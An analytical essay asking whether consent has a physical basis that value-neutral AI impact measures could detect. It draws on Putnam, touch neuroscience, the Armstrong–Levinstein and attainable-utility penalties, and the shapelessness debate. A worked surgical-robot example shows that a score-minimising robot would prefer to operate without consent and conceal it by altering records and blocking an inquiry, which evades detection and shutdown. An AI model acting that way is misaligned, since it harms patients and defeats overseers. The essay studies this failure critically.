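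Consent can also end before the act does. Suppose a patient under local anaesthetic agrees to an operation and twenty minutes later tells the surgeon to stop. If he carries on, his hands may move just as they would have if she had said nothing, and her signed form is still in the file. Suppose a sedative then erases her memory of objecting. Her brain may come to match that of a patient who never objected, but it is hard to believe that forgetting restored the surgeon's permission. The physical difference then lies in what she said some minutes earlier, which only the staff remember. If she had changed her mind silently, the mental theory would imply that the permission had lapsed, while a theory that requires behaviour for consent could also require it for withdrawal.

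### Matching brains on Twin Earth

In these cases, matching patients agree to the same thing, and the outside world affects whether their agreement is valid. A 1970s thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests that patients with matching brains might also agree to different things.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different compound, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earthling and his double on Twin Earth could be in the same psychological state when they used the word "water". Putnam argued that the Earthling's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. What a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. (Human bodies are full of water, so the doubles could not literally match, but the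 argument works just as well with a substance that is not found in the body.)

The same reasoning applies to consent if what a person agrees to depends on his surroundings, as reference does. Suppose the two men each agree to let a doctor rinse a wound with "water". The Earthling has agreed to H₂O and his double to XYZ. If a traveller brought XYZ to Earth and secretly used it on the Earthling, the Earthling would not have consented to the treatment, although his double's agreement would have covered it.

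Two women with matching brains could consent to different things. Suppose each thinks of her boyfriend and decides that he may come in, but one woman's boyfriend is Adam and the other's is Adam's identical twin, Ben. Each woman's thought is about her own boyfriend because of her past dealings with him, not because of how he looks. Adam therefore has the first woman's permission to come in, but not the second's.

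Some philosophers resist applying Putnam's conclusion to the mind and hold that the doubles share an inner state whose content does not depend on the environment. A defender of the mental theory could say that both women are in the same state of consent, which permits a different man to enter in each case. This keeps consent in the head, but it would help a harm test little, because the test must establish whether this man may enter, and that still depends on something outside the woman's brain.

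### The same touch under different beliefs

Experiments in psychology and neuroscience confirm that people's beliefs about an act can change how their bodies register it. For *Primary somatosensory cortex discriminates affective significance in social touch*, Gazzola, Spezio and colleagues (2012) scanned the brains of 18 men while a woman stroked their legs. The men were aged 21 to 31, according to HealthDay's *Who's Touching You Affects How It Feels*. Synchronised videos led them to believe that the person touching them was sometimes a woman and sometimes a man, and the woman did not know which they believed. The response of the primary somatosensory cortex, an early stage in the brain's processing of touch, varied with the believed sex of the toucher.

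Kreuder, Scheele and colleagues used much the same method in a larger study of 96 romantic couples, *How the Brain Codes Intimacy* (2017), scanning one member of each couple. Participants believed that either their partner or a stranger of the opposite sex was stroking their legs, but the same male experimenter always did it, wearing cotton gloves. They rated the supposed partner's touch as more pleasant. The study also tested the hormone oxytocin. Among participants given a placebo instead, the supposed partner's touch produced more activity in several brain regions, including the somatosensory cortex. The experimenter knew which condition he was in, so he may have unintentionally varied his touch slightly.

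The evidence is more mixed when the touchers are real. In *Relationship-specific Encoding of Social Touch in Somatosensory and Insular Cortices* (Suvilehto, Renvall and Nummenmaa, 2020), partners and strangers trained to use similar speed and pressure stroked the upper thighs of 19 people. A classifier used activity in the primary somatosensory cortex to tell a partner's touch from an opposite-sex stranger's with 62% accuracy (chance was 50%). It could not distinguish male from female strangers in any region tested, which fits poorly with the result of Gazzola and colleagues, although the designs differed. The participants could see whose hand it was. Suvilehto and colleagues cite earlier work in which attributing a touch to a human or a computer changed neither people's ratings of it nor the electrical brain responses measured.

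Pain may depend on beliefs too. In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave participants electric shocks at a voltage set for each person to be "very uncomfortable". Someone working with the researchers posed as each participant's partner and chose the participant's task. In one condition the partner chose the shocks. In the other, the partner chose a harmless musical pitch task, but participants learned that the system had swapped the choices without the partner's knowledge. On a seven-point discomfort scale, the 43 participants in the analysis rated intentional shocks at 3.62 on average and unintentional ones at 3.00. The groups had not differed in practice trials, and only those who received unintentional shocks became used to them. The gap is fairly large, at about 0.7 of a standard deviation, but its true size is uncertain with so few participants and a p-value of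 .03. The study also relied on self-reports, which are weak evidence of where in the body the difference arises.

None of these experiments varied consent. The volunteers in both couples studies had given written consent. In the study by Suvilehto and colleagues, volunteers marked on body maps where various people might touch them, and strangers' hands were generally unwelcome on the upper thigh. Yet all of them had agreed to let strangers stroke them there for the experiment. If their brains responded differently to the stranger and the partner, they did so even though both had permission. A detector trained on such differences would learn to recognise intimacy or pleasure, and might put a welcome medical examination in the same category as an assault.

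The deception in the couples study also matches the case of the identical twin. The participants' brains responded according to who they believed was stroking their legs, when it was actually another man. A scan could therefore help to show what someone thought she was agreeing to, but not whether she was right.

### How wide and how long

The supervenience base for consent must therefore extend well beyond the patient. It includes her brain, any words or signs she gave, and often what the other person knew, intended and had done before. It also includes whatever determines what her thoughts refer to, such as which man she has been seeing, and sometimes the laws that determine whether she is old enough to decide or whether a threat was illegal.

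The supervenience base has to cover at least the period from the decision to the end of the act, so that it includes any change of mind. It often has to start earlier, to include a threat made the week before or the surgeon's training. Where legal age matters, it has to go back to the person's birth. Conditional consent might also extend it past the end of the act. For example, a patient might let a hospital keep a tissue sample only on condition that it destroys the sample within a year. Whether she consented might then depend on what the hospital does later, though one could also say that she consented at the time and the hospital later broke its promise.

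Whether a handshake is consensual may depend on only a few seconds and two people, but no fixed radius or period is enough for every case. One reason is that consent requires certain things not to have happened. A single threat can invalidate a yes, and a recording of that threat may be enough evidence. Showing that nobody threatened the patient would require a record of every occasion on which someone could have done so. Similarly, the surgeon who falsely claimed forty operations may look and move just like an honest colleague, and no recording of any single day would show that the operations never took place.

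## Whether impact measures can use the difference

Impact measures usually compare what happens if a system acts with what happens if it does nothing. Some compare the resulting states of the world, and others compare how well the system could still achieve various goals. A designer might hope to use such a measure as a value-neutral criterion for harm. If the system described the world finely enough to register refusals, injuries and complaints, wrongful acts might show up as larger disturbances than innocent ones, and a system that kept its disturbances small would avoid wrongful acts. The shortcut is appealing because consent can depend on events long before an act and far away from it, and the test would not have to locate them.

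### Distance from inaction

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give a system the utility function U = u − μR, where u rewards the task, such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets the penalty's weight. Their baseline is the world in which the system never turns on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagine that the start signal must pass through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it does not.

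No system could leave the world physically unchanged, because even a slight movement rearranges particles and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a list of variables V and treat worlds with the same values as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

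R = max_v |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|,

which is the largest difference that switching on the system makes to the probability of any combination of values. They would want millions or billions of variables, diverse enough that a system could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

That list is meant to catch a takeover of the world, and a single operation would hardly register on it. A simpler measure shows more clearly what happens with consent. Let xᵢ(a) be the value of feature i if the system takes action a, and xᵢ(∅) its value if the system does nothing. The distance is

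d(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [xᵢ(a) ≠ xᵢ(∅)],

where the bracket equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match, and wᵢ is the weight of the feature. If every weight is 1, the measure just counts the features that the action changes.

Much of the physical difference between consent and its absence lies in the past, and comparing an action with inaction removes that part. Suppose a patient told a nurse last week that she did not want an operation. Her refusal is the same whether or not a surgical robot operates on her today, so it adds nothing to the distance between the world where the robot operates and the world where it does not. An earlier yes cancels out in the same way. To count this past difference, the designer has to add a feature that joins past and present, such as "the patient refused and the operation went ahead", which can be true only if the robot acts.

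### Two operations, scored

In an invented example, a surgical robot could perform either of two operations, one on a patient who agreed and one on a patient who refused. If an impact measure counts changes in only 10 features of bodily movement, and each operation changes all 10, both operations score 10.

On a much finer description, the consensual operation changes 422 features: the 10 movements, 400 features of the patient's tissue and 12 others, which include the robot's explanation of the risks, the form it prepares and a follow-up appointment. The nonconsensual operation involves the same movements and tissue changes, but the robot skips the explanation and the form, so only 5 other features change, for a total of 415. The overridden refusal adds 1 more, bringing the total to 416. The finer description therefore distinguishes the two operations, consistent with the supervenience reply.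 But the wrongful operation gets the lower score, because asking for permission also changes the world.

| Description and weights | Consensual | Nonconsensual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 features of bodily movement | 10 | 10 |
| Fine description, every weight 1 | 422 | 416 |
| Fine description, weight 8 on the overridden refusal | 422 | 423 |
| Every weight 1, and people discover the act | 422 | 476 |
| Every weight 1, and the robot hides the act by changing 5 more features | 422 | 421 |

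A designer could give the refusal more weight. If its weight is w, the nonconsensual operation scores 415 + w, which exceeds 422 only if w is greater than 7. Physics doesn't supply such a number. Weighting features by obvious physical quantities would even give the refusal less weight, since a spoken "no" takes less time and moves less air than a conversation about risks. A weight of 8 would also be too low at a hospital whose longer consent procedure changed 440 features, where the refusal would need a weight above 25. The designer could make the weight enormous, but then the measure would amount to a rule against overriding refusals, because the other features would barely affect the result. The rule would also need exceptions, such as one for a delirious patient who pushes away an oxygen mask.

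Counting more finely doesn't avoid the choice of weights, because splitting an event into more features has the same effect as giving it more weight. Splitting the refusal into eight features, such as its pitch, its volume and the movement of the patient's lips, raises the nonconsensual operation's score to 423 with every weight still at 1. Splitting the other patient's yes in the same way would raise the consensual score too.

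Now suppose people discover the nonconsensual operation. The complaint, inquiry and court case that follow change 60 more features, raising the score to 476. The measure now ranks the two operations correctly, but most of the penalty comes from the discovery, and the robot can avoid that part by keeping the operation secret. If altering the records and blocking the inquiry changes only 5 features, the concealed operation scores 421, still one less than the consensual one, so a robot that minimised this score would prefer to operate without consent and conceal it.

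Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an action has low impact if nobody could later tell whether it happened. Their example is a nineteenth-century Londoner whose life left no record. The test assumes an ideal reasoner with access to a whole slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on, so hiding a file from the police would not be enough to make an action low impact. Still, a scar and a missing piece of eardrum leave fewer traces if no lawsuit follows.

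### What the system could still achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures changes in a system's ability to pursue other goals instead of comparing states of the world directly. Designers are likely to give a system a slightly wrong goal and want to correct it later. The system should therefore preserve its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that this preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

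The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function Rᵢ. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the system could collect under goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The system then maximises R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where R is its main reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Scale(s) can be the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose two auxiliary goals each have an attainable value of 10 if the system does nothing. An action that lowers one to 8 and raises the other to 11 has a penalty of 2 + 1 = 3 and a scale of 20. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, this reduces the system's reward by about 0.1. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a system that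 avoided being switched off would become better able to achieve nearly any goal, and designers want to penalise that.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds with randomly drawn auxiliary goals. They used 30 goals by default and reported that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. This matters for a value-neutral criterion because random goals contain no information about what people want. In one grid, the agent can bump into a pacing human and remove them from the board, which counts as a side effect. But that human cannot agree or refuse, so the test covers only damage.

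Attainable utility preservation can tell the two operations apart only if the patient's refusal makes some auxiliary goal easier or harder for the robot to achieve. If the robot has the same instruments, battery charge and hospital access after either operation, its penalties will be nearly equal. But staff who learned of the nonconsensual operation would probably shut the robot down. After a shutdown every attainable value is zero, so the penalty equals the scale, and the robot loses the full λ. Like the distance measure, this measure would penalise the wrongful act mainly for being found out, at least if the robot looked far enough ahead to foresee the shutdown.

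The underlying difficulty is that, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, the futures that attainable utility preservation protects are the agent's own options. A patient who loses her hearing can no longer work as a piano tuner, but the robot can still do everything it could do before. Computing the patient's options instead would make the measure more sensitive to injuries, but it would still not distinguish between two patients who lose the same tissue and the same options when only one of them consented.

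Recent work tends to use the penalty as one part of a larger method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the penalty's form but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, and adjusts the penalty's strength as the system runs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines a penalty for side effects, measured against inaction at each step, with theory of mind, the ability to represent what others think and want. That combination might eventually detect a refusal, but it would do so by modeling the person's mind.

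### A bucket of water

The best-known dispute over whether impact measures can do without human preferences is about a robot kicking a bucket of water into a pool. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket at its edge. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the water in the pool. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket in, and Stuart Armstrong asks whether that kick is reversible.

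If people care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket back in. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and recovering the same molecules would be impossible. The water might be ordinary, somebody might have balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it might be from the last bath a widow's husband took before he died. The bucket and the kick could look the same in all three cases.

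Armstrong rejects the safe policy of never touching the bucket because nearly every action is irreversible by the standards of some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot must be willing to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and the shortcut is worth taking. Similarly, a surgical robot that refused to make irreversible cuts would avoid wronging patients only by failing to treat them.

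In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the example rests on a misunderstanding of his method. Attainable utility preservation can use reward functions defined over what the system senses, so it doesn't need to describe molecules or define which buckets count as the same. Its purpose is to stop a system from catastrophically taking power away from people, and a robot that needlessly spares a bucket does no damage. Armstrong replied that the method's random goals might or might not include some that depend on the salt. Whether the robot spares the bucket would then depend on which goals the designer happened to draw, when it should depend on what the water is worth to people.

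Michael Cohen suggested that cost could be a proxy for how much people care about something. For most goals, a bucket of water with the same salts is as good as the original. Losing an expensive mixture would produce a larger penalty than losing a cheap one, because a system that needed it would have to pay more to replace it. He said he was very unsure whether the method would behave this way. If it does, it works for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which is cheap to imitate and matters to one person because of where it came from. Consent is like the bathwater in that its history matters too.

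Donald Hobson pointed out that buckets that look alike today can have very different consequences. If the contents will go into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salt is slightly wrong, a system that predicts far enough ahead will find a large physical difference between an exploded reactor and a working one. He proposed that the system should avoid predictably affecting large amounts of energy. It could shuffle cards or stir the air, but could not move its elbow in exactly the way that would cause a hurricane. Hobson thought this might break the problem into parts that need no human judgment, but said he would not be surprised if nothing of the kind worked.

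His reply has some force in the case of consent, because people who object to an operation usually complain, sue, change hospitals or stop trusting doctors, and a system could predict this. But the size of these effects depends on what the victim can do. A patient with a lawyer will cause more disturbance than one who is too frightened to complain, and a patient who never learns of the operation will cause none. A test based on consequences would therefore give the least protection to patients who cannot protect themselves.

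Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had developed her own impact measure, thought the talk of molecules distracted from Armstrong's point. A measure with no information about human preferences cannot distinguish a bucket with sentimental value from one without. Turner's method may give the same answer under many descriptions of the world, but only if each description includes whatever people care about. A value-agnostic measure cannot check whether its own description does, so it could use one that leaves out the widow and assign both buckets the same penalty.

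Krakovna proposed two adjustments. The designer can lower the weight of the whole penalty so that the robot will kick the bucket when its task is urgent, such as reaching a fire on the far side of the pool. The designer can also put more weight on particular states or goals to protect valuable water, perhaps by inferring people's preferences from how they have already arranged the world. She thought an impact measure would still be useful if it needed less information about preferences than a full account of human values. Armstrong agreed. He had claimed that such methods need some human preferences but not all, partly because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

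Two years later Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that an impact measure probably could not be both value-agnostic and useful. She did not think this mattered much, because preferences can enter through the description of the world or through the weights. She was less certain that learning a measure with preferences in it would be easier than learning human values in general. One possible advantage was that a separate impact penalty would make the system's goals easier for people to interpret.

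Turner also accepts the physical half of the supervenience reply. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he notes that something must be physically different for an event to feel impactful, but that "not all differences are impactful". He argues that people judge impact by how an event changes their ability to get what they want. One commenter objected that a system would then need a detailed understanding of human values and concepts to work out which actions have a high impact. Turner answered that his theory describes why people find things impactful and is not yet a proposal for what to build. When building a system, he favoured removing its incentive to take power from people, which he thought would require no progress in teaching systems human values. If that works, it could prevent a catastrophe and still leave a system free to commit an ordinary battery.

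### Who chooses the grain

Armstrong and Krakovna's argument generalizes to an objection to distance measures. A distance measure needs a coarse description of the world, or every action will count as an enormous change. According to the objection, whoever chooses what the description leaves out must consult human concerns, so the choice of variables reintroduces the values that the designer kept out of the formula.

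Armstrong and Levinstein come close to conceding this. They say they really want "no important impact", which would rule out eliminating humanity but allow the US president's atoms to end up slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. They also consider replacing the list of variables with a large set of utility functions and checking that the system makes little expected difference to any of them. They suggest that an AI could pick functions that probably include actual or potential human ones, with others added as a precaution. This approach needs some information about human values, though much less than a correct theory of them.

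The objection is too strong if it applies to every possible description. In the same discussion of the bucket, Hobson pointed out that some coarse descriptions are better than others for reasons unrelated to human taste. The total mass and average speed of the sand in a shaken box help predict its near future, while a number computed by scrambling the position of a single atom is almost useless for this. An alien physicist could also prefer the first description for that reason.

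But the details that help prediction are not always the ones that matter to people. Armstrong answered that what people count as the same state changes with their purposes. Someone who just needs a liquid will accept tinted alcohol in place of the water, while the widow will accept no substitute. A description chosen for prediction might include a patient's refusal if refusals tend to lead to lawsuits, but omit the refusal of a patient who is about to die anyway, because it has few consequences. Because this way of choosing details is value-neutral, it can leave out a fact that the wrong depends on.

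A designer could instead rely on the system's own world-model. One commenter on Turner's post argued that any useful system will represent what matters and leave out the air it displaces, so it will provide a sensible measure of impact without extra design work. A surgical robot would certainly need a detailed representation of tissue. Whether it also needed to represent refusals would depend on its task and on what people did when it ignored a refusal. Limiting a system to what humans can sense has a similar weakness, because it would hide an odourless poisonous gas along with the air molecules.

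### Asking the operator

If no formula can separate good large impacts from bad ones, the system could report every large impact to a human operator and wait. The measure would then only have to find changes that might matter, and the operator would decide whether they do. This more modest use seems sensible for rare and drastic actions.

Practically every operation makes large and irreversible changes to somebody's body. A surgical robot that may not exceed a low limit on impact could not operate at all, and one that must ask its operator before exceeding the limit would have to ask before every procedure. The queries would also be unreliable unless the threshold were very low. In the invented example, a threshold of 420 would send the consensual operation, which scores 422, to the operator and let the nonconsensual one through at 416. A threshold of 400 would send both to the operator,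 but the measure would not help to tell them apart, so the operator would have to find out whether the patient had agreed. The operator's approval also cannot replace the patient's, since an operator can approve surgery without the patient's consent, which is battery.

Some figures on the burden of such queries already exist for software agents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents, such as editing a file or sending a message, into five classes by how far someone could undo them. By default, its system requests human approval for actions in the three least reversible classes. In 1,209 recorded runs of an AI agent with no attack, the system would have requested approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A cruder rule based on whether an action reads or writes data would have produced 1,895 requests, so sorting by reversibility did not reduce the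 number of interruptions.

The extra detail did appear to help against attacks. The researchers could trace 29 successful attacks to a particular action. Their system would have stopped that action in all 29 cases, and the cruder rule in 18. The 11 additional cases all depended on treating web page retrieval as a possible way to leak data. The recordings came from a single model, and a real refusal might have changed what happened next. Waghmare and Sufi also say that reversibility does not replace authorisation. Their top class includes sending information to outsiders, because deleting a message does not make its readers forget it. That class would include both a letter its author wanted to send and one she had forbidden anyone to send.

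### Harm relative to preferences and permissions

*Counterfactual Harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, gives up value-neutrality and defines harm relative to preferences, represented as a utility function over outcomes. An action harms someone to the extent that the outcome is worse, by that function, than what would have happened under a default action. An impact measure penalises a cure because the cure changes the patient, whereas this definition counts only changes for the worse.

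*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea to train systems that make a series of decisions. It replaces the outcome Y with

Rₜ(a) = Yₜ(a) − β · HR(Xₜ; a, a′),

where HR is the rate of harm from action a in situation X compared with a reference action a′, and β sets how strongly the system should avoid harm. One of its illustrations is surgery for patients at an early stage of a disease, some of whom may end up with a worse quality of life than less invasive treatment would have given them. The designer has to decide which outcomes are better and which action to use as the reference. The same operation may look harmless compared with no treatment and harmful compared with a course of tablets.

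This approach handles the cure better than a distance measure does, but it accounts for consent only if the preferences include it. If the utility function covers only health, a skilful operation on an unwilling patient improves her outcome and counts as a benefit. If the function also includes her wish not to undergo surgery, the definition gives her refusal a weight, and the operation may count as harmful. That weight comes from her preferences, which supply the number above 7 that the physical description lacked.

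Even then, a preference is different from a permission. If a woman reluctantly lets her neighbour park in her drive, he does her no wrong, but a measure of how far an outcome falls short of what she wants would penalise him.

A benchmark for office software treats permission separately from both preferences and the size of a change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives AI agents email, calendar and ticketing tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised, plus a few bookkeeping changes. Any change the agent makes that is not on the list counts as a side effect. Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 15.2% included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs in which the agent achieved the user's goal.

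A program can compute W \ A without any judgment about values, because people have already written A for each task. The measure records departures from authorisation, not the harm they do. It counts an unrequested comment on a linked ticket against the agent even if nobody minds the comment, and it ignores a change that harms the user if the user authorised it.

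## Whether consent can be picked out in physical terms

Even if a system's world-model contained every physical difference between consensual and nonconsensual acts, including the patients' brain states, the surgeons' careers and last week's threats, the system would still have to sort the acts into consensual and nonconsensual. Some groups are easy to find from physical facts. Someone who has watched a magnet attract iron nails but not copper coins can predict what it will do to a new nail without knowing what anybody wants. Tin openers are harder to group this way. McNaughton and Rawling remark in *Naturalism and Normativity* that they are physical objects but that physics can't capture their grouping. A claw with a wooden handle and an electric machine with a magnet are both tin openers because people want to eat what is in tins.

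### Shapeless concepts

Some philosophers think that all evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things a concept covers have no real similarity describable in non-evaluative terms. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen traces the idea to John McDowell, who argued in 1981 that supervenience does not rule it out. If cruelty is shapeless, someone could list thousands of cruel acts in purely physical language and still find nothing in that language to explain why just these acts belong together, so the list would not teach anyone to recognise the next cruel act.

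In Margaret Little's examples, kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, though a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not. Simon Kirchin adds that the relevant features keep changing. Refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if it protects her teeth, and sharing the chocolate might be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. He thinks such variations can continue indefinitely, so the concept "outruns" any non-ethical description.

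Consent seems to work the same way. A patient can agree by signing a form, nodding or rolling up a sleeve, and a footballer agrees to be tackled by walking onto the pitch. A patient who nods has not consented if she misheard the question. If the surgeon repeats it and she nods again, she has consented, unless a man in the corridor is holding her child hostage.

If a non-evaluative pattern did match a concept such as cruelty, Debbie Roberts argues, an outsider could learn to apply the concept by watching the people who use it, without ever engaging with the evaluations they use it to make. She finds this implausible. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) argues that anyone who thinks such a concept can't be separated into a description and an evaluation is committed to shapelessness, the view that no non-evaluative pattern matches the concept. Designers of a value-neutral criterion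 would like an AI system that works roughly as Roberts's outsider does.

The thesis has little direct support. Väyrynen finds no positive argument for it in the literature, and the boldest conclusion he has seen anyone defend is Kirchin's, that the thesis is true for all we know. It also matters whether the thesis denies only that the meaning of "cruelty" gives us a physical formula for it, or denies that any such formula exists. Nobody learns a formula by learning what the word means, but people might still discover one, as chemists discovered what water is made of. If a formula exists, a system with a complete world-model could discover it too.

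### How finite learners manage

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be a pattern. They begin with how descriptive information guides moral judgement. We learn that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we think it right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again.

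Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their case. People learn a concept from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones. If those examples had nothing in common at the natural level, it would be incredible that people applied the same word so consistently. The shared pattern may be extremely complex, and it may be disjunctive (of the form "this or that"). Suppose there are only four games. The first two share feature F₁, the middle two share F₂ and the last two share F₃. No feature belongs to all four, but every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃.

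The acts on any list share the disjunctive property of being on that list, but, as with the lookup table, this doesn't determine how to classify new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith need a pattern short enough to learn, and Tsu cites Jay Garfield's objection that nobody has produced one, even for "game". Tsu also describes ways to explain competence without a common feature. In Eleanor Rosch's experiments, people identified robins as birds faster than they did penguins, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like. John Horty thinks people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, along with the exceptions. And people consistently apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry.

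These examples are stronger evidence against a single common feature than against any pattern at all. A finite brain or a machine can store typical cases, or defaults with exceptions. Jade even supports the other side, because a chemist who knows that jade is either jadeite or nephrite can sort new stones without caring about jewellery. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are probably right that competent speakers follow some finite procedure, but that does not show that anyone could work it out by studying only the things it sorts.

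On McDowell's view, the cases may belong together because of how people respond to them, and people acquire that response by sharing a way of life. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common and still not understand why they count as pious. A complete world-model would include the Chinese observers as well as the dancer, so it would contain a physical pattern. But that pattern involves the brains and upbringing of the people who judge, and the system would have to study those people to find it.

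Väyrynen makes a different objection, that shapelessness does not show that a concept is evaluative. For all he knows, nothing outside psychology unites the cases of "pain" or of "belief", which would make those concepts shapeless too. Something similar may hold in biology. Removing a gene may leave development unchanged because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells can disrupt it badly. Biologists can classify bodily structures by their role in development without any information about human values, even if no molecular description fits every case. So even if consent had no pattern that physics could describe, a system might still find it through psychology, provided that consent is more like belief than like cruelty.

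### Consent as a fact and as a verdict

Whether consent is evaluative depends on which sense of the word is meant. Westen, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, shows the ambiguity with two ways of stating the law on sex with minors. Some jurisdictions hold that an underage girl's consent is "no defense", and others that she is "too young to consent". The legal effect is the same, but the first phrase refers to factual consent, here the girl's actual choice, and the second to legal consent.

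Statutes from the 1970s differed in the same way. Under Canada's criminal code, a man could commit rape even with a woman's consent if he extorted it by threats, impersonated her husband or lied about the nature of the act. The English act referred only to whether she consented and left such conditions to the meaning of "consent".

A value-neutral system could plausibly identify factual consent, which for Westen includes wanting something outright, preferring it in the circumstances, and being indifferent enough to leave the matter to others. These are psychological states, and one can report that someone is in one of them without saying that her choice should count. But a harm test based on factual consent would classify a robbery as harmless whenever the victim preferred losing his wallet to being stabbed.

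Legal consent requires a choice made with sufficient competence, knowledge and freedom, and what counts as sufficient in a jurisdiction is a value judgement. Valid consent in the moral sense also seems to be a thick concept, like courage or selfishness, the latter an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Someone who calls consent valid is saying that a person made a choice and judging that choice good enough to permit the act.

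A system could learn the legal boundary from statutes and court records without sharing the legislators' values, but it would then copy whatever they had decided. Westen points out that the law sometimes treats a woman as consenting when she has made no such choice. A marital exemption treats a wife as having agreed in advance to sex with her husband. Under another rule, a woman who agreed at the start still legally consents even if she emphatically changes her mind. A test that followed those laws would classify some rapes as harmless. To reject the laws, its designer would need a view about which choices ought to count.

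### What a good predictor would find

If valid consent is a value-laden category, like "important side effect", it would be hard to identify even for a system that predicts the world extremely well. An exact definition of "magnetic" in the system's own factual language would be short, but one of valid consent would be long, because the category's boundary shifts wherever some human concern applies.

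Training on examples doesn't remove the difficulty, because a learner tends to adopt a simple category that fits the examples it has seen. Suppose programmers teach a system the category "person" without including any examples of brains frozen after death in the hope of revival. By most simple measures a frozen brain is more like a rock than like a living woman, so the system will probably exclude it. People who hesitate to destroy the brain do so for reasons that didn't affect how any of the training examples were classified.

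A system might learn to identify consent from thousands of operations on alert adults whose earlier decisions and present wishes agreed. It might then encounter a woman who signed a refusal of tube feeding in case she developed dementia, and who now has dementia and cheerfully accepts the tube. Even if the system's world-model contained every physical fact about her, the training cases would not settle whether her signature or her present acceptance should count. People who know all the facts can disagree about it.

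The argument is about exact boundaries, and most operations are far from one. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the AI researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason for optimism about ordinary cases. The hypothesis is that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away, and that many kinds of learner will therefore settle on the same few summaries of what does. For example, an engineer can use temperature and pressure to predict what a gas will do to a piston without tracking its molecules.

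Whether a patient was willing could be such a summary, since it helps predict complaints, retaliation and lost trust. The concept would therefore be useful even to a system that didn't care about patients.

The consequences of a nonconsensual act, such as fear, loss of trust and lawsuits, do not all depend on the same thing. Legal consent predicts lawsuits better than willingness does. In a country with a marital exemption to its rape law, a wife whose husband forces her to have sex may be unable to take him to court, though her fear and loss of trust may be like any other victim's. A good predictor would therefore separately track several things, including whether she was willing, whether she said so and whether a court would rule in her favor. Its predictions would not show which of these makes an act permissible.

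If the hypothesis is right, the message could be much shorter, because the designer could point to concepts the system already has instead of describing consent in terms of particles. Choosing which concepts to point to would still take some knowledge of human values, though far less than a full account of them.

### Reading willingness from behaviour

A system might try to find out whether a patient was willing through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards people are pursuing from what they do. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour can't settle the matter, however much of it the system sees.

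They assume that the system already knows the person's entire policy π, which says what she would do in every situation. They model her as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) = π, but very different pairs fit. The simplest case is a patient who signs a consent form.

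| Reward for signing | Reward for refusing | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward | She signs |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | She signs |
| 0 | 0 | Signs whatever the rewards are | She signs |

The patient in the top row wants the operation. The patient in the second row wants to avoid it but reliably acts against her own wishes, and the patient in the last row wants nothing. Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces the behaviour that policy specifies.

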